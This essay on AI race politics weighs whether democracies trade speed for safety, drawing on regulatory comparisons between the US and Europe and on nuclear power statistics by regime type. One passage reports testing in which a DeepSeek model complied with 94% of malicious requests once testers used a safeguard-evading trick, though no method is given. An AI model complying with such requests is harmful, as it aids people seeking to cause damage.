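# Do democratic governments reliably trade technological speed for safety?

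## The claim and four ways to test it

Governments slow technologies down with rules such as requiring drug companies to run trials before a sale, licensing each nuclear power station, and sometimes banning a line of research. These rules can prevent accidents and deaths, but they also take time and money, and a country that adopts them may fall behind one that does not. Political scientists who study these choices often compare countries by regime type, meaning how far free elections, courts and a free press decide who rules and limit what the rulers can do. They usually score it on a scale from autocracy to democracy.

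Some arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that democracies will accept slower development in return for safety and that autocracies will not. Much policy depends on this assumption. If democracies would use a lead in AI to make time for safety work, then restricting the sale of advanced chips to China makes the world safer. If they would use the lead to go faster still, the restrictions need another justification, such as military power or human rights. One can check the assumption against what governments did when they faced comparable choices over nuclear power, genetically modified crops, medicines, chemicals, genetic engineering and weapons.

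### What the proponents argue

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stated the claim in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. Amodei argued that if American and Chinese developers are equally advanced, neither side has a reason to slow down, because the technology has too much economic and military value. He said export controls on chips could put American developers ahead. With a two-year lead, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" on making the systems safe and still stay ahead. Amodei added that the plan might be futile.

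Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made much the same argument in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it for safety, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment. A two-month lead, he wrote, would leave "no margin at all for safety".

The strongest version of the claim is that a democratic government that leads its rivals will give up part of its lead to make a dangerous technology safe, because voters, judges and journalists can force it to. It also holds that an autocratic government with the same lead would keep going, because nobody can stop it. The condition about the lead matters because both Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect a democracy in a close race to press on, and the race may be close. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on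 competition with China, put the best US models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and expressed hope that tighter controls would extend this lead to 12 to 24 months. The condition also makes the claim hard to refute, since a defender can always say that a reckless democracy's lead was too short.

Anthropic offered some evidence that safety practice already differs between the two countries. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. But these figures compare companies rather than governments, and when Amodei spoke to ChinaTalk, no law required American developers to adopt the safety policies that some had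 adopted voluntarily. The gap may be due as much to the companies' customers and resources as to their countries' forms of government.

In Stanford Engineering's podcast *The future of emerging technologies*, former US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice accepted that new technologies will bring some mistakes and said, "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", where congressional hearings and investigative reporters would expose them. She expected China to hide them, as it did with COVID. She concluded that the United States should "run hard and run fast", with a light touch on regulation. This makes some sense, because a society that repairs its errors well needs less precaution, the practice of regulating early and strictly while the evidence of harm is still uncertain. But the reasoning fails for errors too large to repair, which are the ones that worry Amodei and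 Aschenbrenner most.

### The opposite worry

Other writers, and at times Amodei himself, fear that democracies are too slow. His 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI can go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses. A legislature that takes years to agree on a safety rule lets the technology advance at full speed in the meantime, so slow government does not necessarily mean slow technology.

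Gardels (2026) went further in *Why China Will Rule AI*, arguing that open societies have no institution with the authority to impose control on AI and can only hope that companies slow down themselves. China's Communist Party has that authority and uses it. Gardels cited an article by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, whose list of AI threats began with "political" and "ideological security", followed by cyberattacks and espionage. A party guarding its own rule may well restrain AI firmly, but that restraint would not necessarily protect anyone else.

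Some also worry that democracies adopt AI too slowly. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the latest AI models be in use within 30 days of their public release. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow took the order as a sign of anxiety about a "democracy speed gap" and warned that democracies might drop legislative oversight and public accountability to compete. Enow thought the choice between speed and democracy was a false one, and cited the European Union's AI Act as a case where long deliberation had revealed risks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on the risk analyst Chauncey Starr's distinction between autocracies and military organisations, which set safety thresholds to preserve the regime, and democracies, which also weigh the risk to each individual. The paper argues that as US AI policy becomes more military, it moves towards the autocratic approach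 without the public deliberation that such a change would require.

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow down, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democracies then try to bring in authoritarian governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that Anthropic was winning the commercial race its chief executive proposed to slow, and that the current situation was "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Readers who doubt Karpf's suspicion of motives can still accept this description. The country with the most advanced AI was a democracy, and its leading companies were racing.

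### Why democracy might favour safety, and why it might not

The argument that democracies favour caution starts with elections, because people exposed to a risk can vote and a government that ignores them may lose office. For this to work, voters must want safety, notice when they are not getting it, and blame the right politicians. On AI, the first condition seems to hold. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey across several countries, found that citizens tend to prefer safety over innovation. The preference was weakest in China and India. India holds competitive elections, so regime type cannot easily explain why the two countries had similar results. The survey suggests that people in countries at an earlier stage of development, with significant AI sectors, want growth. It also found that elite respondents put less weight on safety than other people did, and that AI governance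 is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand", so much of the public's support for safety does not reach policy.

Reporters can expose harms that a company or ministry would rather hide. Victims can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives firms a reason to take care even where no regulator has written a rule. Judges can stop projects that break the law. But industry can challenge a safety rule in court as easily as residents can challenge a factory. Democracies also tend to have many veto players, political scientists' term for people or bodies that must consent before policy can change. Veto players protect existing policy, whether it is strict or lax.

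Publicity can overcome such obstacles, at least for a while. In *Billionaire Backlash*, the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that public opinion usually loses to corporate lobbying until a scandal turns it into outrage. According to a review in Prospect, they first noticed the pattern in the passage of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial law that followed the 2008 crash. The interviewer in the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* said scandals have a mixed record of leading to policy change, especially in the United States. When they do lead to it, the change comes after something has gone wrong.

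Several pressures push elected governments towards speed. Organised industries lobby against costly rules. Voters want safety, but they also want jobs, cheap goods and new medicines. A politician with a few years in office faces the consequences of a delay now, while the accident it prevents might have happened under a successor, and voters don't give governments credit for accidents that never occurred. Governments also fear falling behind rivals. Anthropic expects that in a neck-and-neck race governments "could become reluctant" to pass safety policies, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that the standard objection to American AI safety laws, that China would jump ahead, was "absolutely correct". Game theorists have built formal models of such races.

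Some of these pressures are stronger in autocracies. A government without elections often justifies its rule by economic growth, so a failure of growth endangers the regime, as *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out. That gives it a reason to keep development fast. The paper also gives a reason to slow development, which is that autonomous AI agents, which police cannot threaten, could undermine the regime or break its laws. Judging from theory alone, an autocracy could favor either speed or safety.

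### Who gains and who pays

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book on nine regulatory programmes, the American political scientist James Q. Wilson emphasised who bears the costs of regulation more than regime type. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) reviews the book at length. A policy's gains and losses can each be concentrated on a few organised parties or diffuse, spread thinly over many people, which gives four kinds of politics. The examples here come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching slide.

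| Kind of politics | Who gains | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | A few | Many | River and harbour works |
| Entrepreneurial | Many | A few | Closing a tax loophole |
| Interest group | A few | A few others | Telecommunications rules |
| Majoritarian | Many | Many | Increases in welfare |

Tax loopholes show why the distribution matters. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter written for students of political analysis, describes how the beneficiaries of a loophole lobby for it while everyone else pays slightly more tax and does not notice. Closing the loophole is much harder, because the few who benefit will fight to keep it and the millions who pay for it have little reason to oppose them. Those millions must first be organised by someone, who is the "entrepreneur" of the name.

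Safety rules often belong in the entrepreneurial row, because a handful of manufacturers would pay for them, while the people the rules would save are scattered and do not know they would be saved. The chapter makes this point about future victims of gun violence. About 80% of Americans in both main parties favoured stronger background checks at gun shows, but Congress repeatedly voted the proposal down because the National Rifle Association was well organised and the future victims could not be. Elections alone did not turn the preference of a large majority into a rule. Politicians may still act for an unorganised public if they expect it to become angry and vote accordingly, which is why scandal matters here too.

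Wilson's scheme has weaknesses. DeLong noted that the legal scholar Peter Schuck had asked what happens in the common situation where nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will be distributed. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* adds that politics shapes this distribution, so it cannot simply be treated as a cause, and instead sorts policies by which side has organised. Both objections apply to AI. A law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, looks entrepreneurial if it burdens a few large developers for everyone's benefit. If the same law keeps smaller competitors out, as people suspicious of the companies' appeals believe, it looks more like client politics.

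### Dread

Public fear does not follow the number of deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that well-intended safety policies may fail if officials do not understand how people think about hazards. A dread risk is one that people fear more than its expected deaths suggest, because it seems catastrophic, involuntary or uncontrollable. Radiation is the usual example. Slovic reported in *The perception gap* (2012) that the public in the United States and elsewhere consistently rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and natural radon gas as much lower ones. Most radiation experts are less worried than the public about nuclear power and more worried about X-rays and radon.

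If elected governments respond to public opinion, we would expect them to regulate dreaded technologies strictly and familiar ones loosely, however many people each kills. This would improve safety in some cases, but it would not amount to a general willingness to give up speed for safety. An observer who looked only at nuclear power could easily mistake responsiveness to opinion for that general willingness.

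### What "reliably" has to mean

A government planning around democratic restraint needs to know that restraint will hold in the specific case it faces, so occasional examples of caution are not enough. Four tests make "reliably" more precise.

*Consistency* is whether democracies that face the same risk make the same choice. If two rich democracies with the same evidence adopt opposite rules, something other than regime type explains the difference, perhaps the strength of an industry or the design of an agency.

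The test of *difference* is whether democracies are stricter than autocracies. The measure is stringency, meaning how far a rule's bans, limits and requirements restrict those who make or use a technology. Comparisons have to allow for wealth, because most rich countries are democracies and rich people can better afford caution. They also have to allow for enforcement, because a strict law doesn't slow anyone down if officials ignore it.

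*Timing* is whether governments act before harm or only after it. This test is hard for anyone to pass. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic asked only for transparency rules while AI's risks were unclear, and called for binding ones once it thought the danger was clear. Rice's hearings and investigative reports are designed to follow mistakes, so a democracy could correct its errors well and still fail this test.

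*Durability* is whether restraint lasts when it requires sacrifice and rivals are competing. A moratorium, or halt to an activity, is easy to sustain when few people want the product and no competitor is close. Durability is the most important test for the claim about AI, because AI has enormous commercial value and a rival is not far behind. It is also the test on which the claim's proponents are least confident.

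### Famous cases, and the difference between slow and safe

The best-known cases are a poor sample. People remember the technologies that governments banned after a public outcry, or the disasters they failed to prevent, and forget the thousands of hazards that officials dealt with quietly or never took up. Statisticians call this selection bias, because whether a case is remembered is connected with how the government responded, which is what we want to measure. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, set out to explain why risks that experts rate as minor often cause strong public concern and large effects on society. Those risks become famous, and democracies are also most likely to have acted on them. Scholarly collections can have a milder form of the problem. Wilson admitted that the agencies in *The Politics of Regulation* were there "by no particular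 plan". One remedy is to draw cases at random, as researchers did with 100 risks in the United States and Europe.

Even a fair sample can mislead if one counts every delay as a gain in safety. In a passage of Wilson's book that DeLong highlights, officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fear another thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960, far more than the deaths of patients whom an earlier approval might have saved. People harmed by a bad approval can be identified and appear in newspapers, but most of those harmed by a late one do not know that the delay harmed them. An agency in this position will lean towards delay, and past some point delay kills more people than it saves.

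Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but he also wants new medicines to become available faster. New drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the American and European regulatory systems, and he worries that these systems will delay treatments that AI helps to discover. Fast development also sometimes improves safety directly. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. A model that finds such flaws is also useful to attackers.

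Slowing down helps only if someone uses the extra time. In Amodei's view, a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones: "what would you do with the extra time?" By 2026, however, he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

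## One hundred risks regulated in the United States and Europe

The United States and the countries of Western Europe are rich democracies with access to the same science, and they have faced mostly the same hazards since the 1960s. Comparing their rules is therefore a good test of whether democracies regulate risk consistently. Two groups of scholars have made this comparison and reached different conclusions. Neither group included autocracies, so their work cannot show whether regime type affects regulation.

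### Vogel's reversal

In *Whose Precaution After All?* (2003), the law professor Jonathan Wiener disputed the conventional view that Europeans are more cautious about risk than Americans. As an example of that view, he quoted Pascal Lamy, then the European Union's trade commissioner, who said in 1999 that Americans would allow a product if nobody had proved a risk, while Europeans would refuse to authorise it if there was a chance of one.

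The political scientist David Vogel thinks Europe earned its reputation for stricter regulation only recently. In The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary of his book of the same name, he argued that American health, safety and environmental standards were likely to be stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990. His examples include pesticides, car exhaust, new drugs and ozone-depleting chemicals. After 1990 the pattern reversed. Europe restricted hormones in beef, antibiotics in animal feed, genetically modified crops, industrial chemicals and greenhouse gases, while the United States did less or nothing.

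The ozone case shows how far democracies could differ in the earlier period. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), which summarizes a 2011 book by Wiener and other critics of Vogel, describes how the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol cans in 1978. Sweden and Norway did the same, while Britain, France and Italy did little, despite having access to the same research. Between 1974 and 1985 American consumption of the two main CFCs fell by about 45%, and European consumption rose by 10%. Scientists did not identify the Antarctic ozone hole until 1985, so the countries that banned CFCs in aerosols had acted before anyone saw the damage.

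Two of the three causes Vogel gives for the reversal are public opinion and the preferences of political leaders. After 1990, public alarm about unacceptable risks became more intense and more frequent in Europe, while surveys suggest that Americans had become more satisfied with existing rules. Some of the largest expansions of American environmental regulation came under two Republican presidents, Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush, but from the mid-1990s Republicans in Congress strongly opposed such regulation. European leaders, including influential ones on the right, tied the growth of the single market to tougher common standards.

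The remaining cause is the criteria for making policy. American courts and agencies increasingly demanded a rigorous risk assessment before a new rule, which guards against regulating something harmless. After several failures that many blamed on lax rules, Europeans adopted precaution as a formal principle, which makes it less likely that a real hazard goes unregulated.

If Vogel is right, democracy does not determine how strictly a country regulates. The United States held free elections before and after 1990, but its rules still stopped being stricter than Europe's.

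### A random draw

Vogel chose his cases himself, which exposes his thesis to selection bias. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid this by drawing risks at random. They collected every list of risks they could find in studies of risk perception and similar work, which gave them 11,992 entries from 252 sources. They dropped entries about other regions and a few that no government could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. They then merged duplicates, such as "policework" and "being a policeman", and drew 100 risks from the remaining 2,878.

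For each of the 100 risks, the researchers looked up the rules in force in every year from 1970 to 2004. They defined Europe as Western Europe and looked for both EU rules and the strictest country's rules. For the United States, they used federal rules unless a state had acted earlier or more strictly. This method hides disagreements within Europe, like the one over aerosols, and covers only written rules, not enforcement.

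Two researchers, working separately, scored each year and then settled their differences by discussion. A year scored +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or, as often happened, the researchers could not tell. On ozone in city air, for instance, the EU set a lower limit than the United States but let a place exceed it 26 times a year, while the United States allowed only one. The researchers therefore recorded their confidence in each judgment, from 0 to 3. A year's weighted score is its score multiplied by the confidence and divided by 3, and a risk's weighted score is the average over 35 years.

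Highway safety, one of the 100 risks, has a weighted score of +0.67 in the list that Fabry and Garbasso reprint. The simplest explanation is that European rules were stricter in all 35 years and the researchers' confidence was always 2 out of 3. Each year would then score 1 × 2/3, or 0.67, and the average would be the same. With full confidence, the score would have been 1.

Now suppose American rules had been stricter for the first 20 years and European rules for the last 15, again with a confidence of 2. The average would be (−20 + 15) × 2/3 ÷ 35, or about −0.10, so a complete reversal of the kind Vogel describes would look almost like a tie. Hammitt and his co-authors therefore also followed the scores year by year and sorted the risks by pattern.

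### Equal on average, different case by case

Across all 100 risks, the average weighted score was +0.04 and the unweighted one −0.02, on a scale from −1 to +1. Neither differs significantly from zero. The scores shifted modestly towards Europe after 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average rose by 0.06 and the unweighted one by 0.12, equivalent to three to six of the 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

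Even this shift is uncertain. The two researchers' weighted scores differed by 0.10 on average, which is more than the weighted shift, although both researchers found the same drift after 1990. The team also worked in the United States and had more trouble tracing older European rules, which may have made America look stricter in the early years than it was.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
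|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Moved towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

Of the 21 risks that moved towards Europe, only 5 reversed fully, with the United States stricter at the start and Europe stricter at the end. One risk reversed fully in the other direction.

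Hammitt and colleagues concluded that precaution in Europe and America was "very similar". That is true of the averages, but it does not show that the two sides passed the test of consistency. For 12 of the 33 risks in the first row, the researchers found no rules and recorded a tie by default. Of the other 88 risks, only 21 were tied throughout the period. On the remaining 67, one side was stricter for at least part of that time, and the averages were similar because each side was stricter about different risks. Some of these gaps may be trivial, since the scores record only which side was stricter, not by how much. Still, knowing that a country was a democracy would have helped little in guessing how it treated a particular risk.

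The random draw also has drawbacks. It includes sake, snowboarding, burglary and horse riding, which have little to do with the pace of technology, and it contains near-duplicates. Four entries concern genetic engineering, all scored +0.29, and three concern amusement parks and similar attractions, all scored −0.26. The sample therefore provides fewer than 100 independent tests, and only some of them involve a government choosing between speed and safety.

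### Where American rules were stricter

The critics' case studies add several examples that do not fit the view that Europe was cautious after 1990. The most striking is mad cow disease, which Britain first identified in its cattle in 1985 and had confirmed in about 178,000 animals by 2003. According to Fabry and Garbasso, the United States banned British beef earlier than the EU did and for far longer. The FDA also turned away blood donors who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, although no study had shown that blood could transmit the human form of the disease. Vogel judged the beef case differently. He left out blood donation because his book covers only risks that businesses cause.

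Europe, by contrast, was stricter about beef hormones. It banned them in 1985, citing uncertain effects, but also because it feared that different national rules would break up its internal market. When the World Trade Organization ruled against the ban, Europe kept it and accepted American tariffs worth up to about $100 million a year. In both beef cases, however, much of the cost presumably fell on foreign farmers, who had no vote in the country that made the rule. *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) found that trade protection fitted only part of the pattern of such differences.

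The United States and Europe both took precautions against diesel emissions but focused on different pollutants. American rules were stricter on diesel exhaust, a source of fine particles, and diesels made up only about 1% of new car sales in the United States. In the EU, where policy concentrated on cutting carbon dioxide, their share rose from 28% in 2000 to over 52% in 2010. Diesel engines of that period typically emitted less carbon dioxide than petrol engines but more soot, so a government that was strict about either pollutant could easily end up lax about the other.

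Tobacco is a clearer case, since smoking rules scored −0.51, the third-largest American lead in the sample. The critics also name terrorism, but the evidence is thinner because war and terrorism scored −0.04, nearly a tie. Precaution against terrorists also rarely means giving up a useful technology.

### Do the important risks count for more?

Several reviewers preferred Vogel's account. One, Adam Burgess, complained that the critics had focused on details and missed the larger pattern. Vogel and Burgess both suggested that the study would have found a larger shift towards Europe if it had weighted risks by importance. This objection is serious because someone who wants to know how governments will handle a powerful new technology cares about a few very large risks, and an average that counts roller coasters as heavily as air pollution may not help much.

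In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) replied that the risks in the two books that kill and sicken the most people are arguably tobacco and fine particles, and that the United States was stricter on both after 1990. They conceded that Europe was stricter on climate change. They also re-examined the 80 or so risks in their sample that businesses cause, the group Vogel says he is writing about. All five full reversals were in this group, but they made up only 6% of it, compared with 5% of the whole sample. They argued that Vogel could be right only if these few risks were many times more important than all the others, which they thought highly implausible.

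The last argument is weaker than the first. If tobacco and fine particles do far more harm than most of the list, a handful of risks can outweigh the rest. The argument also leaves out the 16 risks that moved towards Europe without fully reversing. Vogel measures importance by cost and political salience as well as by harm, so a count of deaths is not a full rebuttal. But he never drew a representative sample of important risks either, so he has shown a reversal only in the cases he picked.

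The critics had better evidence against Vogel's third cause, which includes the American practice of weighing a rule's costs against its benefits before adopting it. Presidents Carter and Reagan had introduced this requirement at least a decade before 1990, and the EU began to adopt a similar one in 2001. If such analysis makes regulation less precautionary, it should have done so in America before 1990 and in Europe in the years after 2001, but neither fits Vogel's dates.

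Other general explanations did no better. Proportional representation helps green parties into European governments, and American courts give victims stronger claims to damages, which might make early regulation less necessary. Either difference would make Europe stricter on most risks, but neither side was consistently stricter. The party in power did not explain the pattern either, since the scores suggest that American rules became relatively stricter during the 1980s, under Reagan. Wiener and colleagues put more weight on particular crises, the public's response to them, and the people and agencies involved in each case.

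### How large a risk seems

Both camps reject the stereotype of bold Americans and timid Europeans, and psychologists have found little support for it. *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe* (Weber and Ancker, 2010) reviews experiments that separate how large people perceive a risk to be from how willing they are to accept a risk of that perceived size. Countries differ mainly in how large people perceive the risk to be.

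In 1998 Weber and C. K. Hsee asked people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how risky various investments were and what they would pay for them. The Americans saw the most risk and offered the least money, while the Chinese saw the least risk and offered the most. Once they allowed for perceived risk, the national differences in price disappeared. The Germans were closer to the Chinese than to the Americans, even though Germany's political system is more like America's. Weber and Hsee suggested that people worry less about financial risks when family or a welfare state will cushion a loss. In a later experiment the Chinese took more risks than the Americans with money, but not when choosing a painkiller or an essay topic.

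Investment choices are very different from drug or reactor licensing, and Weber and Ancker say that researchers still have to work out how such perceptions contribute to the differences between American and European rules. Recent events probably matter, because people judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example. Canadians worried more about SARS than about terrorism after an outbreak of the lung disease in Toronto, while Americans worried more about terrorism after the September 11 attacks.

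## Nuclear power: cross-country statistics on regime type

The comparison between the United States and Europe left out autocracies. Nuclear power allows a comparison that includes them, because both democracies and dictatorships have built reactors since the 1950s, and the International Atomic Energy Agency records when each project started and finished. Researchers have used such records to test whether regime type affects which countries build reactors, how long construction takes and how governments react to accidents.

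None of these outcomes measures safety directly. A country may have no reactors because its voters fear them, because it has plenty of coal, or because its grid is too small for a large power station. A reactor may take 12 years to build because inspectors demanded stronger pipes or because the builder ran out of money. The statistics can show whether democracies were slower with this technology, but not whether any extra time made anyone safer.

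### Which countries build a first reactor

Neumann, Sorge and colleagues (2020), in *Democratic quality and nuclear power*, studied 166 countries from 1960 to 2017. They used multinomial logistic regression to estimate how a country's characteristics change the likelihood of outcomes such as introducing nuclear power, continuing to use it or doing without it. Less democratic countries were more likely to introduce nuclear power, and countries with at least one nuclear warhead were more likely to keep using it.

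*Nuclear Power Worldwide* (Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues, 2020) also found that potential newcomers to nuclear power tend to be less democratic. Three of its four authors worked on the larger study too, so this is not independent confirmation.

In *Failing the formative phase*, Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021) found that a country's level of democracy, scored from −10 to 10, made almost no difference to when it connected its first sizeable reactor. They studied 79 countries from 1950 to 2018, leaving out those that had never stated an interest in nuclear power or whose grids were too small for it. They date Pakistan's first sizeable reactor to 2000, because the plant it opened in 1972 was tiny by the standards of the time. They also cite an earlier study by Gourley and Stulberg that found no significant effect of democracy on whether a country starts building reactors.

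What mattered most was growth in electricity demand, which raised the odds of a first reactor more than tenfold. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Logistic regression assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X

where p is the probability that a country connects its first reactor in a given year, X is some characteristic of the country, and β₁ is the coefficient that the regression estimates. Raising X by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power β₁, and this multiplier is the odds ratio. For demand growth of more than 2 terawatt-hours a year, the coefficient is 2.6 and the odds ratio is about 13.5.

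If a country has a 1% chance of connecting its first reactor in a given year, multiplying its odds by ten raises that chance to about 9%. The odds rise from 1/99, or 0.0101, to 0.101, which converts to a probability of 0.101 ÷ 1.101. Over ten years, the chance of a first connection would be about 10% at the lower annual rate and more than 60% at the higher one. The 1% starting figure is realistic, since the data contain about 30 first connections in some 3,650 country-years. If the chance were already 50%, tenfold odds would raise it only to 91%.

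The table shows Brutschin and colleagues' coefficients, converted to odds ratios. They ran the regression twice, once for the year of grid connection and once for the year construction began. The ratios in the last four rows are for a rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries typically differ.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio, grid connection | Odds ratio, construction start |
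|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in electricity demand | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| Heavy dependence on imported fuel | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Larger economy | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Foreign policy closer to that of the US | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| More liberalised electricity market | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| More democracy | 0.97 | 0.72 |

Democracy is the only characteristic in the table without a statistically significant effect. But the estimates are imprecise because the data include so few first reactors. The 95% range for the ratio of 0.97 is about 0.57 to 1.65, so the data are compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. The ratio for construction starts, which is closer to what Neumann and colleagues measured, is in the same direction as their result.

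### Why the two studies disagree

Brutschin and colleagues suspect that the apparent effect of autocracy in the larger study came from Soviet foreign policy. The Soviet Union supplied reactors to its European allies in COMECON, the economic organisation of the communist bloc. East Germany, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, all dictatorships, had them by 1983. If a regression leaves out COMECON membership, their reactors will look like an effect of dictatorship.

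In a simpler regression, the odds of getting a first reactor were more than four times as high for COMECON members as for countries in neither COMECON nor the OECD, the Western economic organisation. The odds were about as high for OECD members, most of which were democracies. Being close to a supplier seems to have helped countries get a reactor whether or not they were democracies.

The timing of democratisation may also have misled Neumann and colleagues. By the 1980s, almost every rich OECD country and COMECON member whose electricity demand had ever grown fast already had nuclear power. The exceptions were fossil-fuel exporters, such as Australia and Norway, and politically unstable Turkey. From 1990 to 2010, only China, Romania and Pakistan connected a first sizeable reactor to the grid. Many countries became democracies around this time, and few of them built reactors, but few countries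 under any regime still needed a first reactor and were able to build one.

These explanations are plausible, but Brutschin and colleagues did not fully test them. None of their reported regressions includes both COMECON membership and democracy, and they accept that democracy may have some effect. Treating COMECON membership and regime type as separate factors is also debatable, because Soviet power kept these countries both in the bloc and undemocratic. Hungary's neighbour Austria, a democracy, built a nuclear plant and then stopped its nuclear programme after a referendum, while Hungarians had no such vote.

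### Who sells the reactors

Suppliers still influence which countries adopt nuclear power. Brutschin and colleagues identified four newcomers around 2020. Russia was helping Turkey, Bangladesh and Belarus, and South Korea was helping the United Arab Emirates. Sorge and colleagues concluded that exporting countries' geopolitical interests were the main supply-side factor.

Autocracy may have given Russia an advantage in exporting reactors. The United States dominated reactor exports in the 1960s, but the Soviet Union overtook it in the 1980s. Foreign suppliers began building 33 reactors in roughly the first two decades of this century. Russia and China supplied 19 of them and the United States four. A buyer needs financing, fuel and maintenance for decades. A government that owns its nuclear company and faces little opposition at home can promise these more easily than one that must persuade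 a legislature and may lose the next election. In 2006 the Russian government set aside $54 billion for its nuclear industry, including $17 billion for reactors abroad. It later offered Bangladesh a loan for 90% of the cost of a plant.

American presidents wanted to export reactors, partly to compete with the Soviet Union for allies. In the 1970s, however, Congress tightened the conditions of sale to stop buyers from making nuclear weapons, and American companies lost business as a result. This is a fairly clear case of a democracy giving up a commercial lead for safety, but West Germany and France, also democracies, took some of the contracts.

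Russia's history supports the argument only weakly. Its exports shrank when the country became more open around 1990 and recovered as Vladimir Putin's government became more authoritarian. But the Soviet economy collapsed in the same period and Chernobyl had put off buyers, so it is hard to say how much the political opening contributed to the decline. South Korea's sale to the Emirates also shows that a democracy can compete.

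Exports also complicate the statistics on adoption. If Russia offers cheap credit to governments it wants as allies, and many of these are autocracies, then countries new to nuclear power will tend to be undemocratic whatever they think about its risks.

### How long construction takes

Construction time bears more directly on the claim that democracies will slow down for safety. Thurner, Mittermeier and Küchenhoff (2014), in *How long does it take to build a nuclear power plant?*, analysed every reactor project begun by then. Construction times had risen over the years, which they took as a sign of greater public sensitivity, higher safety standards and more complex projects. According to Brutschin and colleagues, they also found that autocracies built faster.

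Two years later, a second study involving Thurner and Küchenhoff seemed to find the opposite. *The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization* (Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues, 2016) examined 709 reactors on which construction began between 1951 and 2013. It used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that an unfinished reactor will be connected to the grid at any given moment. That chance was about 2.2 times as high in democracies as in mixed regimes, which combine features of democracy and autocracy. The estimate for autocracies was 1.2 times as high as in mixed regimes, but this difference was not statistically significant.

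The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the second study found that democracies built faster than mixed (semi-democratic) regimes and did not directly compare democracies with autocracies. Only 29 of the 709 reactors were in mixed regimes, compared with 490 in democracies and 190 in autocracies. When Csereklyei and colleagues grouped the reactors more finely by model, the estimate for democracies fell slightly, to about 2.0, and was no longer significant.

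The economic results were more robust. Richer countries and those whose economies grew quickly in the five years after construction began finished their reactors sooner. Construction times also varied widely by region, with a median of 56 months in Asia and 84 in the Americas. In *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Benson (2022) noted that the estimates for regime type had very large standard errors and looked for another political cause.

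### Local power as an alternative explanation

Benson proposed decentralisation as the cause, meaning how much authority and capacity regional and local governments have. A nuclear plant supplies electricity to millions of people, but its risks are concentrated on those who live nearby. Residents who oppose a plant would normally have to organise themselves, but an elected local government already represents them as a group. Its politicians have good reason to support them, and it may control land use or environmental permits.

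After political reforms gave local politicians in South Korea more power, Yonggwang county cancelled construction permits for the nuclear plant there and delayed work due to begin in December 1995. In California, the Diablo Canyon plant was essentially finished by 1973 but did not enter commercial operation until 1985. Activists had used state agencies to press for closer scrutiny of the earthquake risk, and the owner had to make major seismic improvements, so the delay there came with added protection.

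Across all countries, federal states took 18 months longer on average to build a reactor than states with a single central government. To check whether this was because they chose more complicated reactors, Benson used each reactor's size, operating temperature, cooling method and other features to predict how long it should take to build. Neither democracies nor decentralised countries had chosen designs with longer predicted construction times.

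Reactors took about 9.5% longer to build for each additional standard deviation of decentralisation, after controlling for these design features, wealth, democracy and several other factors. That is roughly eight months for a typical one-gigawatt reactor, which takes around 86 months to build. The gap between the centralised Finland of the 1970s and the federal United States is three standard deviations, which corresponds to around 30% more building time.

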